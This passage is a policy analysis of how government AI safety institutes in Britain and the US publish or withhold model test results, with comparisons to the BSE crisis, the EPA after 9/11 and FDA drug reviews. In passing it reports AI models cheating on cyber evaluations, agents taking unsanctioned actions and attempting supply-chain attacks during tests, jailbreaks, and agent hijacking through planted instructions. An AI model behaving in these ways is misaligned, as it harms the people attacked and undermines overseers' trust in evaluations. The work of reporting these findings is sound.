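The announcement summarizes the agreements without quoting them. It does not specify whether a developer may block or redact a report, which was the most important question about METR's contracts. Transformer reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three agreements and gave no explanation.

The rules on what American officials may say have since become harder to follow. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, a presidential order of 2 June told three agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency, one of the three, decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

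The White House also completed a framework for voluntary testing in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

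### From color names to named models

UK AISI has become much more open about which models it tests. Almost nothing was public about its earliest test of an unreleased model. In May 2024, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* mentioned that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment, but did not name the model or give the results.

On the same day, the institute published its first results. The models it tested were already publicly available, but it replaced their names with colors. Readers learned that even basic jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) worked on the models, but not which company had made each one. A hospital therefore could not use the results to choose a chatbot, a journalist could not tell which company to ask for an explanation, and other researchers could not repeat the tests on the same models.

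Later that year, the institute published two joint reports with its American counterpart that named the models tested, so customers could connect the results to a product. The first report, published on 19 November 2024, covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, published on 18 December, covered OpenAI's o1. Both institutes tested the models before release but published the results afterward, four weeks after Anthropic launched its model and about two weeks after OpenAI launched the full version of o1.

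### What pooling and delay cost

The Frontier AI Trends Report of 18 December 2025 is UK AISI's broadest publication. It combines two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in areas including hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomy, safeguards and influence over people. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls it the institute's first public overview and gives transparency and public understanding as reasons for publishing it.

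Pooling results from 30 systems can show whether the whole field is improving quickly, which a report on one model cannot. But an average can hide the one developer a reader ought to worry about. If ten models refuse dangerous requests 95% of the time on average, all ten might refuse about 95% of them, or nine might refuse 99% and the tenth only 59%. In the second case, someone with bad intentions only needs to find the tenth model.

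Delays in publishing results are harmful when AI capabilities change quickly. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, as ITPro reported in *AI is getting better at security*, but the public did not see this figure until May. Over a year, the tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the older rate and 5.9 times as long at the newer one. A company that planned its defenses that spring around the older estimate would have prepared for tasks about half as long as the institute expected a year later.

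### The cyber report of December 2026

In 2026 UK AISI began to publish detailed results on individual models more often. In April it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. The institute reported that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

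"The Last Ones" contains a route that its designers deliberately left open to attackers. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, used a harder network called Zero Energy, which had no planted route and had been reviewed by security specialists. The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

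Because the institute published the number of attempts, readers can estimate the uncertainty in its results themselves. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12). The result is therefore strong evidence that the success rate under these conditions is above roughly 78%, but not that it is 100%. The 3 successes in 10 attempts on the earlier network are consistent with a much wider range of success rates.

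The test conditions limit how far the results apply to real companies. The simulation had no security team watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The test also did not measure the safeguards in the public version of the model. The institute disclosed all of this, and its abstract states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on.

Naming the models also helped people act on the findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience. The institute said in its blog post that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the cyber abilities of both Astra models. It used private access to check a developer's claim and told the public the answer, which is close to what one would want from a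 stand-in for public scrutiny. This case was easy in one respect, though, because OpenAI had already acknowledged the risk.

### Why the tests do not certify a model as safe

In 2024 UK AISI said it did not certify models as safe because the science was too new. A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, since a better prompt, better tools or more computing power might have made the difference. AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get nearly as much out of a model as a determined user could.

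In 2026 UK AISI showed that giving agents more computing power changes both their measured ability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A developer's statement that UK AISI tested its model therefore establishes only that testing took place, and a reader should look for what the institute found.

### How many American evaluations CAISI has published

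By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Very few led to a public report on an American model. The table counts reports by CAISI and its predecessor listed on CAISI's pages, in the news list of its parent agency, NIST, and in UK AISI's index up to early December 2026.

| Developer's country | Reports | Models |
|---|---|---|
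| United States | 2 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 (both in 2024, with UK AISI) |
| China | 6 | DeepSeek's 2025 models; Kimi K2 Thinking; DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2; Kimi K3 (with UK AISI); GLM-5.3 |

Two reports from more than 40 evaluations is less than 5%. The percentage is rough because one report can draw on several evaluations, and the count excludes posts about testing methods and cooperation with developers. But both American reports date from 2024, so the count includes no evaluation devoted to an American model since the institute became CAISI in June 2025. At least eight of UK AISI's publications, including the two joint reports, name an American model that it tested.

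CAISI needs much less cooperation to test the Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the model's weights and ran it on their own servers. Z.ai could not withdraw that access afterward, whereas an American company that disliked a report could decline to supply its next model.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models include some results for American models as a comparison, and readers have to look there for its assessment of the most dangerous American models. An appendix to the GLM-5.2 report, for example, gives results from a benchmark that measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

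In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. CAISI has since published reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so ABC News was not quite right when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. In practice, the pause seems to apply only to American models.

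### Misuse, misalignment and the timing of reports

Both institutes publish mostly about misuse (a person using a model to do harm), especially hacking. They differ much more on misalignment, in which the model pursues something its developers and users do not want.

UK AISI has published several studies of misalignment in named models. In November 2025 it described alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it reported on whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research. That September it found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.)

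During a routine UK AISI cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed this, and in October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. The accident supports developers' worries about giving outsiders powerful models with the safeguards off. But because the institute was willing to publish an embarrassing finding about itself, there is reason to trust its other reports somewhat more.

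CAISI's published reports contain little about misalignment. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 covers general ability, hacking, safeguards, and whether an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document. It has no section on whether the model would deceive or sabotage its users. CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score", but this concerns the Chinese Communist Party's line, not human control of AI. CAISI may well test American models for misalignment in private, since its agreements allow for research beyond standard evaluations, but the public cannot tell whether it does.

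Both institutes usually publish their results after a model is released, even when they test it beforehand. UK AISI described its tests of the early version of Opus 4.5 two days after Anthropic released the model, and OpenAI had already released both Astra models by the time of the December report. Publishing earlier would reveal a company's unreleased product, and the company might still fix the problem before release. But publishing afterward means the public learns of a danger too late to influence the decision to release the model.

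*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* is a partial exception. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July, when the model was already in use but before the planned date for the weights. A company cannot take weights back once people have copied them. The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it was well behind the best American models. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

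### The case for confidential feedback

An institute can make a model safer without telling the public anything. Suppose its testers find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. Publishing the prompt immediately would let anyone use it, but if the testers tell only the developer, the company can strengthen the safeguard and let them try again.

The UK government says companies regularly act on the institute's findings. Its factsheet on the Trends Report states that they use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, and its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) adds that the institute helps them fix flaws before wide use. The government has an interest in praising its own institute, but the developers' documents provide some support, and developers have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. Transformer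 found that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered.

Neither document lists any vulnerability that CAISI found. This is weak evidence that CAISI's feedback has achieved less, though a developer might leave out findings from classified tests.

Confidentiality probably also makes it easier for institutes to get access to models. A company that shares models under a voluntary agreement may stop if it expects to be publicly embarrassed each time. An institute that publishes everything could therefore end up with no models to test.

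These are good reasons to keep a flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, but not forever. Software security researchers commonly report a flaw privately and publish it after the repair. In 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far that practice could work for AI safeguards. If flaws are never published, outsiders see only those the developer chooses to mention and have no list of the ones it left unfixed.

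The argument is also weaker for misalignment, because a criminal can do much less with the news that a model lies to its supervisors than with a successful jailbreak. Private feedback can also backfire, since the developer may just train the model to pass the test it failed. UK AISI tries to limit this by not revealing its full testing methods to companies. Outside researchers could also run their own tests, but only if someone tells them that the model lied.

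## Why governments may withhold or slant findings about AI risk

If a government institute finds that a model lied, its government may not want outsiders to know. Governments invest in AI, use it, compete over it and take the blame when it goes wrong, and each gives officials a reason to slant what they tell the public.

### What each motive would lead officials to do

Promoting domestic industry is probably the most familiar motive. Ministers who count on AI for economic growth do not want their own testers to scare away customers and investors. This motive would lead governments to publish lenient reports on domestic companies, or none at all.

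An institute that tests models by invitation also has to keep developers willing to cooperate. Its reports are therefore likely to be gentler on any developer that could withdraw access, including a foreign one, and blunter on models that anyone can download.

Military and intelligence agencies want to use the most capable models and to exploit any flaws those models find in other countries' software. A spy agency that reads a rival's email through such a flaw loses its access once the rival learns of the flaw. Officials with this motive would probably keep findings about hacking and weapons secret, but would have little reason to hide a finding that a model cheats on tests. They might also be tempted to exaggerate the risk from a developer that refuses military work.

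Officials who fear a panic tend to keep the reassuring conclusion and drop the qualifications. They may believe every word they say.

Officials can have personal motives too, such as avoiding blame. An official who let a company release a model has a reason to play down later evidence that it was dangerous, or to withhold the evidence until the decision no longer attracts attention. Civil servants may also hold back findings that would annoy their superiors.

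Two motives could lead an institute or government to overstate AI risk. An institute that wants a bigger budget benefits from frightening results, so one would expect dramatic headlines shortly before spending decisions, with the caveats further down. A government that wants to discredit a foreign rival would publish harsh reports on the rival's models and choose tests on which those models do badly.

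Nearly every government with an AI industry has most of these motives, so having one is weak evidence that a government has withheld or slanted findings. It is more useful to compare what officials knew at the time with what they then told the public.

### Secrecy, delay, selection and wording

Officials can mislead the public in several ways, and some kinds of withholding are perfectly proper:

- **Lawful secrecy** keeps back material that the law allows a government to protect, such as a working recipe for an attack. The public should still be able to learn that something is secret and roughly why.
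- **Delay** means publishing an accurate result after it could have affected a decision.
- **Selective release** means publishing only true results but choosing them so that they give a false overall picture.
- **Misleading wording** means summarizing evidence in a way that the evidence does not support.

Misleading wording is the easiest form of distortion to prove, because an investigator can compare a draft with the published text. Selective release is much harder to prove without a list of what officials left out.

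### British beef and mad cow disease

British government vets identified mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in late 1986. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a judge, reported on the government's handling of the disease in October 2000. The Independent reported that the inquiry cleared the government of lying but criticized its decision to cover up the epidemic for the first six months. Phillips said officials concealed nothing after that, but failed "to give the public a balanced picture about risk".

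In 1989 an expert working party advised that BSE was very unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Officials repeated the reassurance and largely lost sight of the warning. They also told people that beef was safe without always explaining that this depended on slaughterhouses removing the tissues most likely to carry the infection. In 1995, inspectors found that some slaughterhouses had left pieces of spinal cord in carcasses.

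The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy* reports that in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed a beef burger to his four-year-old daughter to show his confidence that beef was safe. New research between 1990 and 1996 changed scientists' advice to the government, but the inquiry found that "the public were never told that scientists' appraisal of that risk had changed". Outside researchers did not hear about the change either, so they could not look for mistakes or help with the work.

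The government's independent scientific committee on BSE helped reassure the public about beef. Its chairman wrote in a letter that the committee had "a high degree of confidence" in the safety of beef in the shops. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003), a review of the inquiry, supports the inquiry's view that the committee's job was to advise the government and not to be seen supporting the beef market. The inquiry also faulted two successive chief medical officers for giving the impression that eating beef carried no risk.

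In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, as variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD). The first victim, a 19-year-old, had died the previous May, and the disease went on to kill nearly 180 people in Britain. What officials had known came out in full only because the next government, formed by the other main party, set up an inquiry.

The inquiry linked the early secrecy partly to worries about exports, which fits the industry motive. Later, the government was mostly trying to prevent an overreaction to a risk it sincerely thought was remote. According to the Health Foundation, a British charity, the inquiry concluded that the reassurance campaign was a mistake that left the public feeling betrayed. The case weakens any defense of an AI institute based on the honesty of its staff, since honest people can mislead the public for years if they are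 confident and worried about panic.

### New York's air after 11 September 2001

The collapse of the World Trade Center covered Lower Manhattan in dust that contained asbestos, lead and glass fibers. One week later the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found in *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) that the agency did not have enough data to make this statement.

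By that day, more than a quarter of the agency's dust samples had contained over 1% asbestos, the level it was using to indicate significant risk. That threshold was only the smallest amount that one testing method could measure, so dust below it could still be harmful. The agency had no results yet for dioxin, polychlorinated biphenyls or fine particles. Laboratories could not analyze 24 of the first 69 air samples for asbestos because dust had clogged the filters.

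EPA officials later explained that "safe" referred only to the long-term effects of asbestos in outdoor air on healthy adults in the general public. It did not cover rescue workers, children, the elderly, short-term effects, other pollutants or the air in apartments and offices. The press releases generally mentioned only the exclusion of rescue workers.

The inspector general also found drafts of two press releases. An official at the White House Council on Environmental Quality had asked for changes to one, and the EPA made all of them. The table lists paraphrases of the main changes.

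| Draft | Version issued on 16 September |
|---|---|
| Dust on Water Street, in the financial district, showed higher levels of asbestos | Outdoor air met workplace standards and was no cause for public concern |
| The samples raised a concern for cleanup workers and people returning to offices nearby | Deleted |
| Dust samples contained 2.1% to 3.3% asbestos, and the EPA counts material at 1% as containing asbestos | The same figures, described as "slightly above" the 1% trigger |
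| No such statement | A Labor Department official said it was safe to go back to work in the financial district |

The edited release kept the figures, but its wording implied that 3.3% was close to 1%. The EPA's chief of staff told investigators that final approval came from the White House, and that national security and the desire to reopen Wall Street had both played a part. The agency's head of communications said, "I did not feel like it was my press release."

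The agency replied that coordination with the White House was normal in a disaster of this size, and that it had put its monitoring data on its website. The inspector general agreed that there was no evidence of concealed data. The Associated Press reported that President Bush's senior environmental adviser defended the White House's involvement on national security grounds. National security might explain why one office had to clear statements, but it is hard to see how it justifies removing a warning to office workers.

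A later EPA draft study concluded that the outdoor air was unlikely to have harmed most people, apart from rescue workers without respirators and anyone caught in the dust of the first few days. The reassurance was therefore partly right, but the agency could not have known that at the time. The editing may still have harmed people indoors. According to the communications chief, the White House official also removed advice that residents have their homes professionally cleaned. Many residents cleaned the dust themselves, and a survey found that most had not followed even the simpler official advice.

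In New York, outsiders could compare the EPA's statements with its published measurements almost from the start. Readers usually can't do this with AI institutes, which tend to publish a summary of tests but keep the evidence private. If an official changed "a serious concern" to "no significant concern", there would be no public record of the change.

### The unpublished red-teaming study

In August 2025, WIRED reported that NIST, the parent agency of the American institute, had never published a study of an exercise it helped run in October 2024. Over two days, a few dozen researchers attacked several AI systems to find their weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data or producing misinformation. The exercise also exposed gaps in NIST's own guidance for testing AI.

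The report was finished near the end of the Biden administration. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One former insider said it had already become difficult to publish papers under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department did not comment.

The agency clearly withheld findings, but the account of its motive comes from anonymous sources. If they are right, staff needed no order to suppress anything because they guessed what their next superiors would dislike. That kind of pressure leaves even less of a record than a White House edit.

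### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI, the American institute, published its first report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. In its tests, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

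Eric Hartford, a developer of openly downloadable models, called the report a political attack presented as science. Hartford pointed out that it contained no evidence of hidden spyware or a deliberate back door, and that people can run DeepSeek's models on their own computers without sending any data to China. These points answer the broad claim that foreign AI is dangerous well, but they do much less to undermine the report's measurements. A business whose agent reads strangers' emails should care how easily a stranger can hijack it, whether or not anyone planned the weakness.

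The choice of tests looks more political. CAISI measured how often Chinese and American models repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party, but it did not run a matching test for misleading claims favored by the American government. A report with only the first test will almost inevitably find a propaganda problem only in Chinese models.

The larger distortion is in which reports CAISI publishes. At least three motives could explain why it has published six reports on Chinese models and two on American ones: promoting American companies, keeping their cooperation, and discrediting their rivals. An innocent explanation is that CAISI can test most of the Chinese models without handling a partner's secrets. But it could do the same with OpenAI's open models, and it has not devoted a report to one. That counts somewhat against the innocent explanation, though those models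 are less capable than the ones OpenAI keeps closed.

CAISI is open about its interest in competition between countries. In May 2026, it said that its work with developers helped the government understand "the state of international AI competition", according to MeriTalk.

There is therefore strong evidence that governments release findings selectively, but it does not establish their motive or show that they slant the measurements themselves. CAISI published browser-attack scores on which American models looked more dangerous than GLM-5.2, which makes it harder to present American models as the safe choice. The assessment of Kimi K3 also carried the UK institute's name.

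### The secret testing framework

The White House finished its AI testing framework by the deadline of 1 August 2026, but it did not publish the framework and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for its release (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

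The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued for them on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

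On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. It did have to list and describe them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it on several grounds, including national security.
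- A seven-page draft of an executive order discusses the legal authority for the framework. The government claimed that it was protected as internal advice.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails, tell AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government said that their names came from confidential customer lists.

Officials argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that they could not separate out any part for release. Some of this is plausible. The framework might describe how the government measures hacking ability, and companies have a fair interest in keeping their customers' names private. It is harder to believe that no sentence in the seven pages, even about deadlines or participants, could be released safely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

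Even without the documents, the list shows that the government was already clearing customers for early access more than a month before it finished the framework. The earliest of the 28 messages is dated 25 June.

The framework contains rules, not findings about any model, so withholding it does not show that officials have slanted a result. But without it, when a company announces that the government reviewed its model, the public cannot tell what the company had to do.

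The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning an unsafe supplier, on national security grounds. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that no credible threat supported the label and that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism during contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Although the label concerned the company as a supplier, not how its models behave, this is the clearest case so far of American officials misstating a risk connected with AI, in this instance by exaggerating it.

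### White House influence over the American institute

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry.

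Reuters had already relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. Cairncross's office also wrote the letter refusing to release the framework.

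A White House official cited coordination problems as the reason for the move. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, but said the president had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers. Some people think a closer connection could bring the center more attention and money. They may be right, and the center needs both. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months.

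The arrangement resembles the one in New York, where specialists took the measurements and the White House approved the wording. Investigators in that case found the edited draft, but nobody has produced one from CAISSI. The reporting therefore shows that the White House has the opportunity to change findings, but not that it has done so.

### Britain's agreements with the companies it tests

The British government has tied itself to developers in a different way. When it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July 2025 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in data centers, the use of AI in government, and more sharing of technical information with the institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was responsible for both the institute and these deals.

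A minister who hopes a company will build data centers in Britain has a reason to dislike a damaging report about that company's models, even though neither agreement is legally binding and the government says that managing security risks helps the economy grow.

So far this shows only that the government had a motive. In autumn 2026 the institute published unflattering findings about unauthorized attacks by both companies' models, which it probably would not have done if the agreements had secured its silence. Kyle did withhold information by refusing to discuss test results publicly, but his refusal covered models from every country, which fits a security motive better than a commercial one.

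### Remedies

Fixed publication dates would make it easier to notice when a government withholds findings. Official statisticians in Britain normally announce a release at least four weeks ahead, so a minister who dislikes a figure cannot quietly postpone it. An AI institute could promise to publish within 30 days of a model's launch and to list any results it was holding back. Fixed dates wouldn't protect its staff from dismissal, however. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the agency that produces American jobs figures, hours after it published, on schedule, a report showing weak job growth.

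Statutory independence might help with that. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte that would establish the American center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the center harder to abolish or redirect, but it would also need to let the center publish without White House approval, since even the EPA, a large and long-established agency, gave way to the White House in 2001.

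An inspector general can obtain drafts and emails that no outsider would see, if staff keep them. In the New York case, investigators found few written records, White House officials declined to meet them, and the report came out almost two years after the press releases. AI developers would release several generations of models in that time. A president can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025, including the EPA's.

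Legislators can read secret material on the public's behalf. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on certain AI systems. But asking is often not enough. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) shows that in October the committee's senior Democrat was still pressing the commerce and energy secretaries to answer earlier oversight requests. A committee's majority can issue a subpoena, while members of the minority mostly rely on letters and publicity.

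Foreign institutes that test the same models are perhaps the best check on selective release, because one government cannot stop another's testers from publishing. The British institute has kept publishing on American models, while its American counterpart has not. Separate reports are more useful for this than joint ones, because two governments have to agree on the wording of a joint report. But a foreign institute usually needs the developer's permission too, and if both governments want the same company's investment, they may find the same results inconvenient.

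## How the US drug regulator publishes reviews of confidential data

A company cannot legally sell a new drug in the United States until it has given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials. Once the FDA approves the drug, it has to publish its staff's reviews of those results, though much of the underlying data stays private. The system has existed long enough for researchers to have measured how much information omitted by companies reaches the public through these reviews.

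### From trial data to a public file

Before starting a trial it intends to use in an application, a company must register the trial with the FDA and specify exactly how it will collect and analyze the data (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*). The company therefore cannot run five trials and submit only the two that worked, or measure ten outcomes and choose the best-looking one afterward.

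The agency then turns the company's data into public documents in six steps:

1. The company submits a new drug application. It includes the raw data and the results, analyzed by the methods the company specified beforehand. (Antibodies and other biological products need a different application, which goes through much the same steps.)
2. The FDA decides within 60 days whether the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency sends a refuse-to-file letter.
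3. Staff from several disciplines, including medicine and statistics, write separate reviews. The statisticians use the raw data to check the company's analyses.
4. One reviewer or manager draws the conclusions together in a summary review, and senior officials add memos stating whether they agree.
5. The FDA sends either an approval letter or a complete response letter, which explains why it will not approve the application in its current form. eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* gives a limit of 180 days for this, though the two sides can agree to extend it.
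6. After an approval, the agency's disclosure staff remove trade secrets and other confidential material from the file and post the rest online.

The U.S. Code calls this file the action package. If the drug's active ingredient is new, the FDA must publish the package within 30 days of approval. It must publish the summary review within 48 hours of approval unless the review needs redaction. For other drugs, the 30 days start when the agency receives its third freedom-of-information request for the package.

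The law also requires the summary review to note disputes with the company and within the review team, and to explain how the agency resolved them. A director who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review. Managers can overrule a reviewer, but once a scientific review is final, neither its author nor management may alter it. If such a rule had applied in 2001, a specialist's finished assessment of New York's air would have become public alongside the press release that the White House edited. The rule does not stop a manager from pressuring a reviewer before the review is final.

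The FDA makes the redactions itself, within categories set by law, whereas Anthropic decides what falls within the categories it agreed with METR. One of the FDA's categories, "confidential commercial information", is fairly broad, so the agency can still remove a lot, but it cannot remove something just because it would embarrass a drug company.

*Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project*, a guide for researchers who compare drugs, warns that the FDA has sometimes posted documents after these deadlines, and that its website generally has none for drugs approved before 1997.

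### Advisory committees

Before deciding on a drug, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts for advice in public. Under the U.S. Code (2020), the agency had to refer every drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain in its decision letter why it had not.

Each committee must include at least two specialists in the disease, a consumer representative, and a drug industry representative whose company is not directly affected by the decision. Federal employees who administer the drug law full time cannot vote. Federal law also bars members from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. The FDA can waive this rule if it needs a member's expertise, but it must make the waiver public.

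The agency has considerable influence over who votes. Half of the participating members at 88 meetings from 2017 to 2021 were temporary, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. An agency that wanted a particular answer could try to choose temporary members who would give it. The FDA later acted in line with 88% of the temporary members' recommendations and 81% of the permanent members', but a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

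The company and the agency normally each write a briefing document, and the FDA posts both shortly before the meeting. There, both present their evidence and answer questions. Anyone, including patients and doctors, can speak during a public session. The committee members then discuss the evidence and usually vote. The vote does not bind the FDA, but within 90 days the responsible official has to review the advice and either announce a final decision or explain why there isn't one yet.

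The public can see evidence at advisory committee meetings before the FDA makes its decision, but the action package is published only afterward. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) note in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that these meetings can reveal trial results that would otherwise remain confidential.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, was a severe test of the system. The drug removes plaques of the protein amyloid beta from the brain. Its developer, Biogen, stopped the two main trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Further analysis appeared to show a benefit in one trial but not the other, and Biogen then applied for approval.

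The advisory committee met on 6 November 2020. The FDA's neurology office viewed the evidence favorably, but Tristan Massie, an FDA statistician, told the meeting there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another study, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. Ten of the eleven voting members rejected the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. Five members voted that the drug affected the underlying biology of the disease and six were uncertain, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

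The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, by a different route called accelerated approval. This lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, as long as the company goes on to test for the benefit itself. The surrogate was the reduction in amyloid plaque, as Dunn (2021) explained to the committee's chair that day in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*. But Dunn, who ran the neurology office, had told the November meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", according to RAPS's *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer’s*. The committee had therefore never discussed the argument that decided the case. Three of its members resigned, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports in *FDA Officials Ignored Scientific Concerns When Approving an Alzheimer’s Drug*.

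The internal disagreement became public within weeks. *Aducanumab (Aduhelm) information* (Wonder, 2021) reported that the FDA posted the summary review and two senior officials' memos on 22 June, 15 days after the approval. That was far beyond the 48-hour deadline, though the law allows extra time for redaction. About a week later, six documents were public, including the full statistical review, according to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2021). MM+M's *Memos reveal extent of FDA's internal discord over Aduhelm* quoted one official acknowledging that the "primary statistical review does not recommend approval". Readers also learned that only the head of the biostatistics office had argued for rejection at a meeting of senior officials on 26 April, according to Healthcare Dive.

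The published file contained much less about how closely the agency had worked with Biogen. Those details came out through an 18-month investigation by the staff of two House committees, who reviewed more than 500,000 pages. *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022) reports that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. The true total is unknown because the FDA did not keep a clear record.

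The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, a format previously reserved for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. During drafting, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had written into the company's own section, where committee members would have taken the regulator's words for the company's. The FDA's internal review concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's own offices disagreed so much.

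Publishing the dissent did not stop the agency from approving the drug, or from initially labeling it for all Alzheimer's patients when the trials had included only people in the early stages. But it gave doctors and insurers information beyond the agency's decision. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted its coverage of the drug, and Biogen withdrew it from the market in January 2024, as AJMC (2025) reports.

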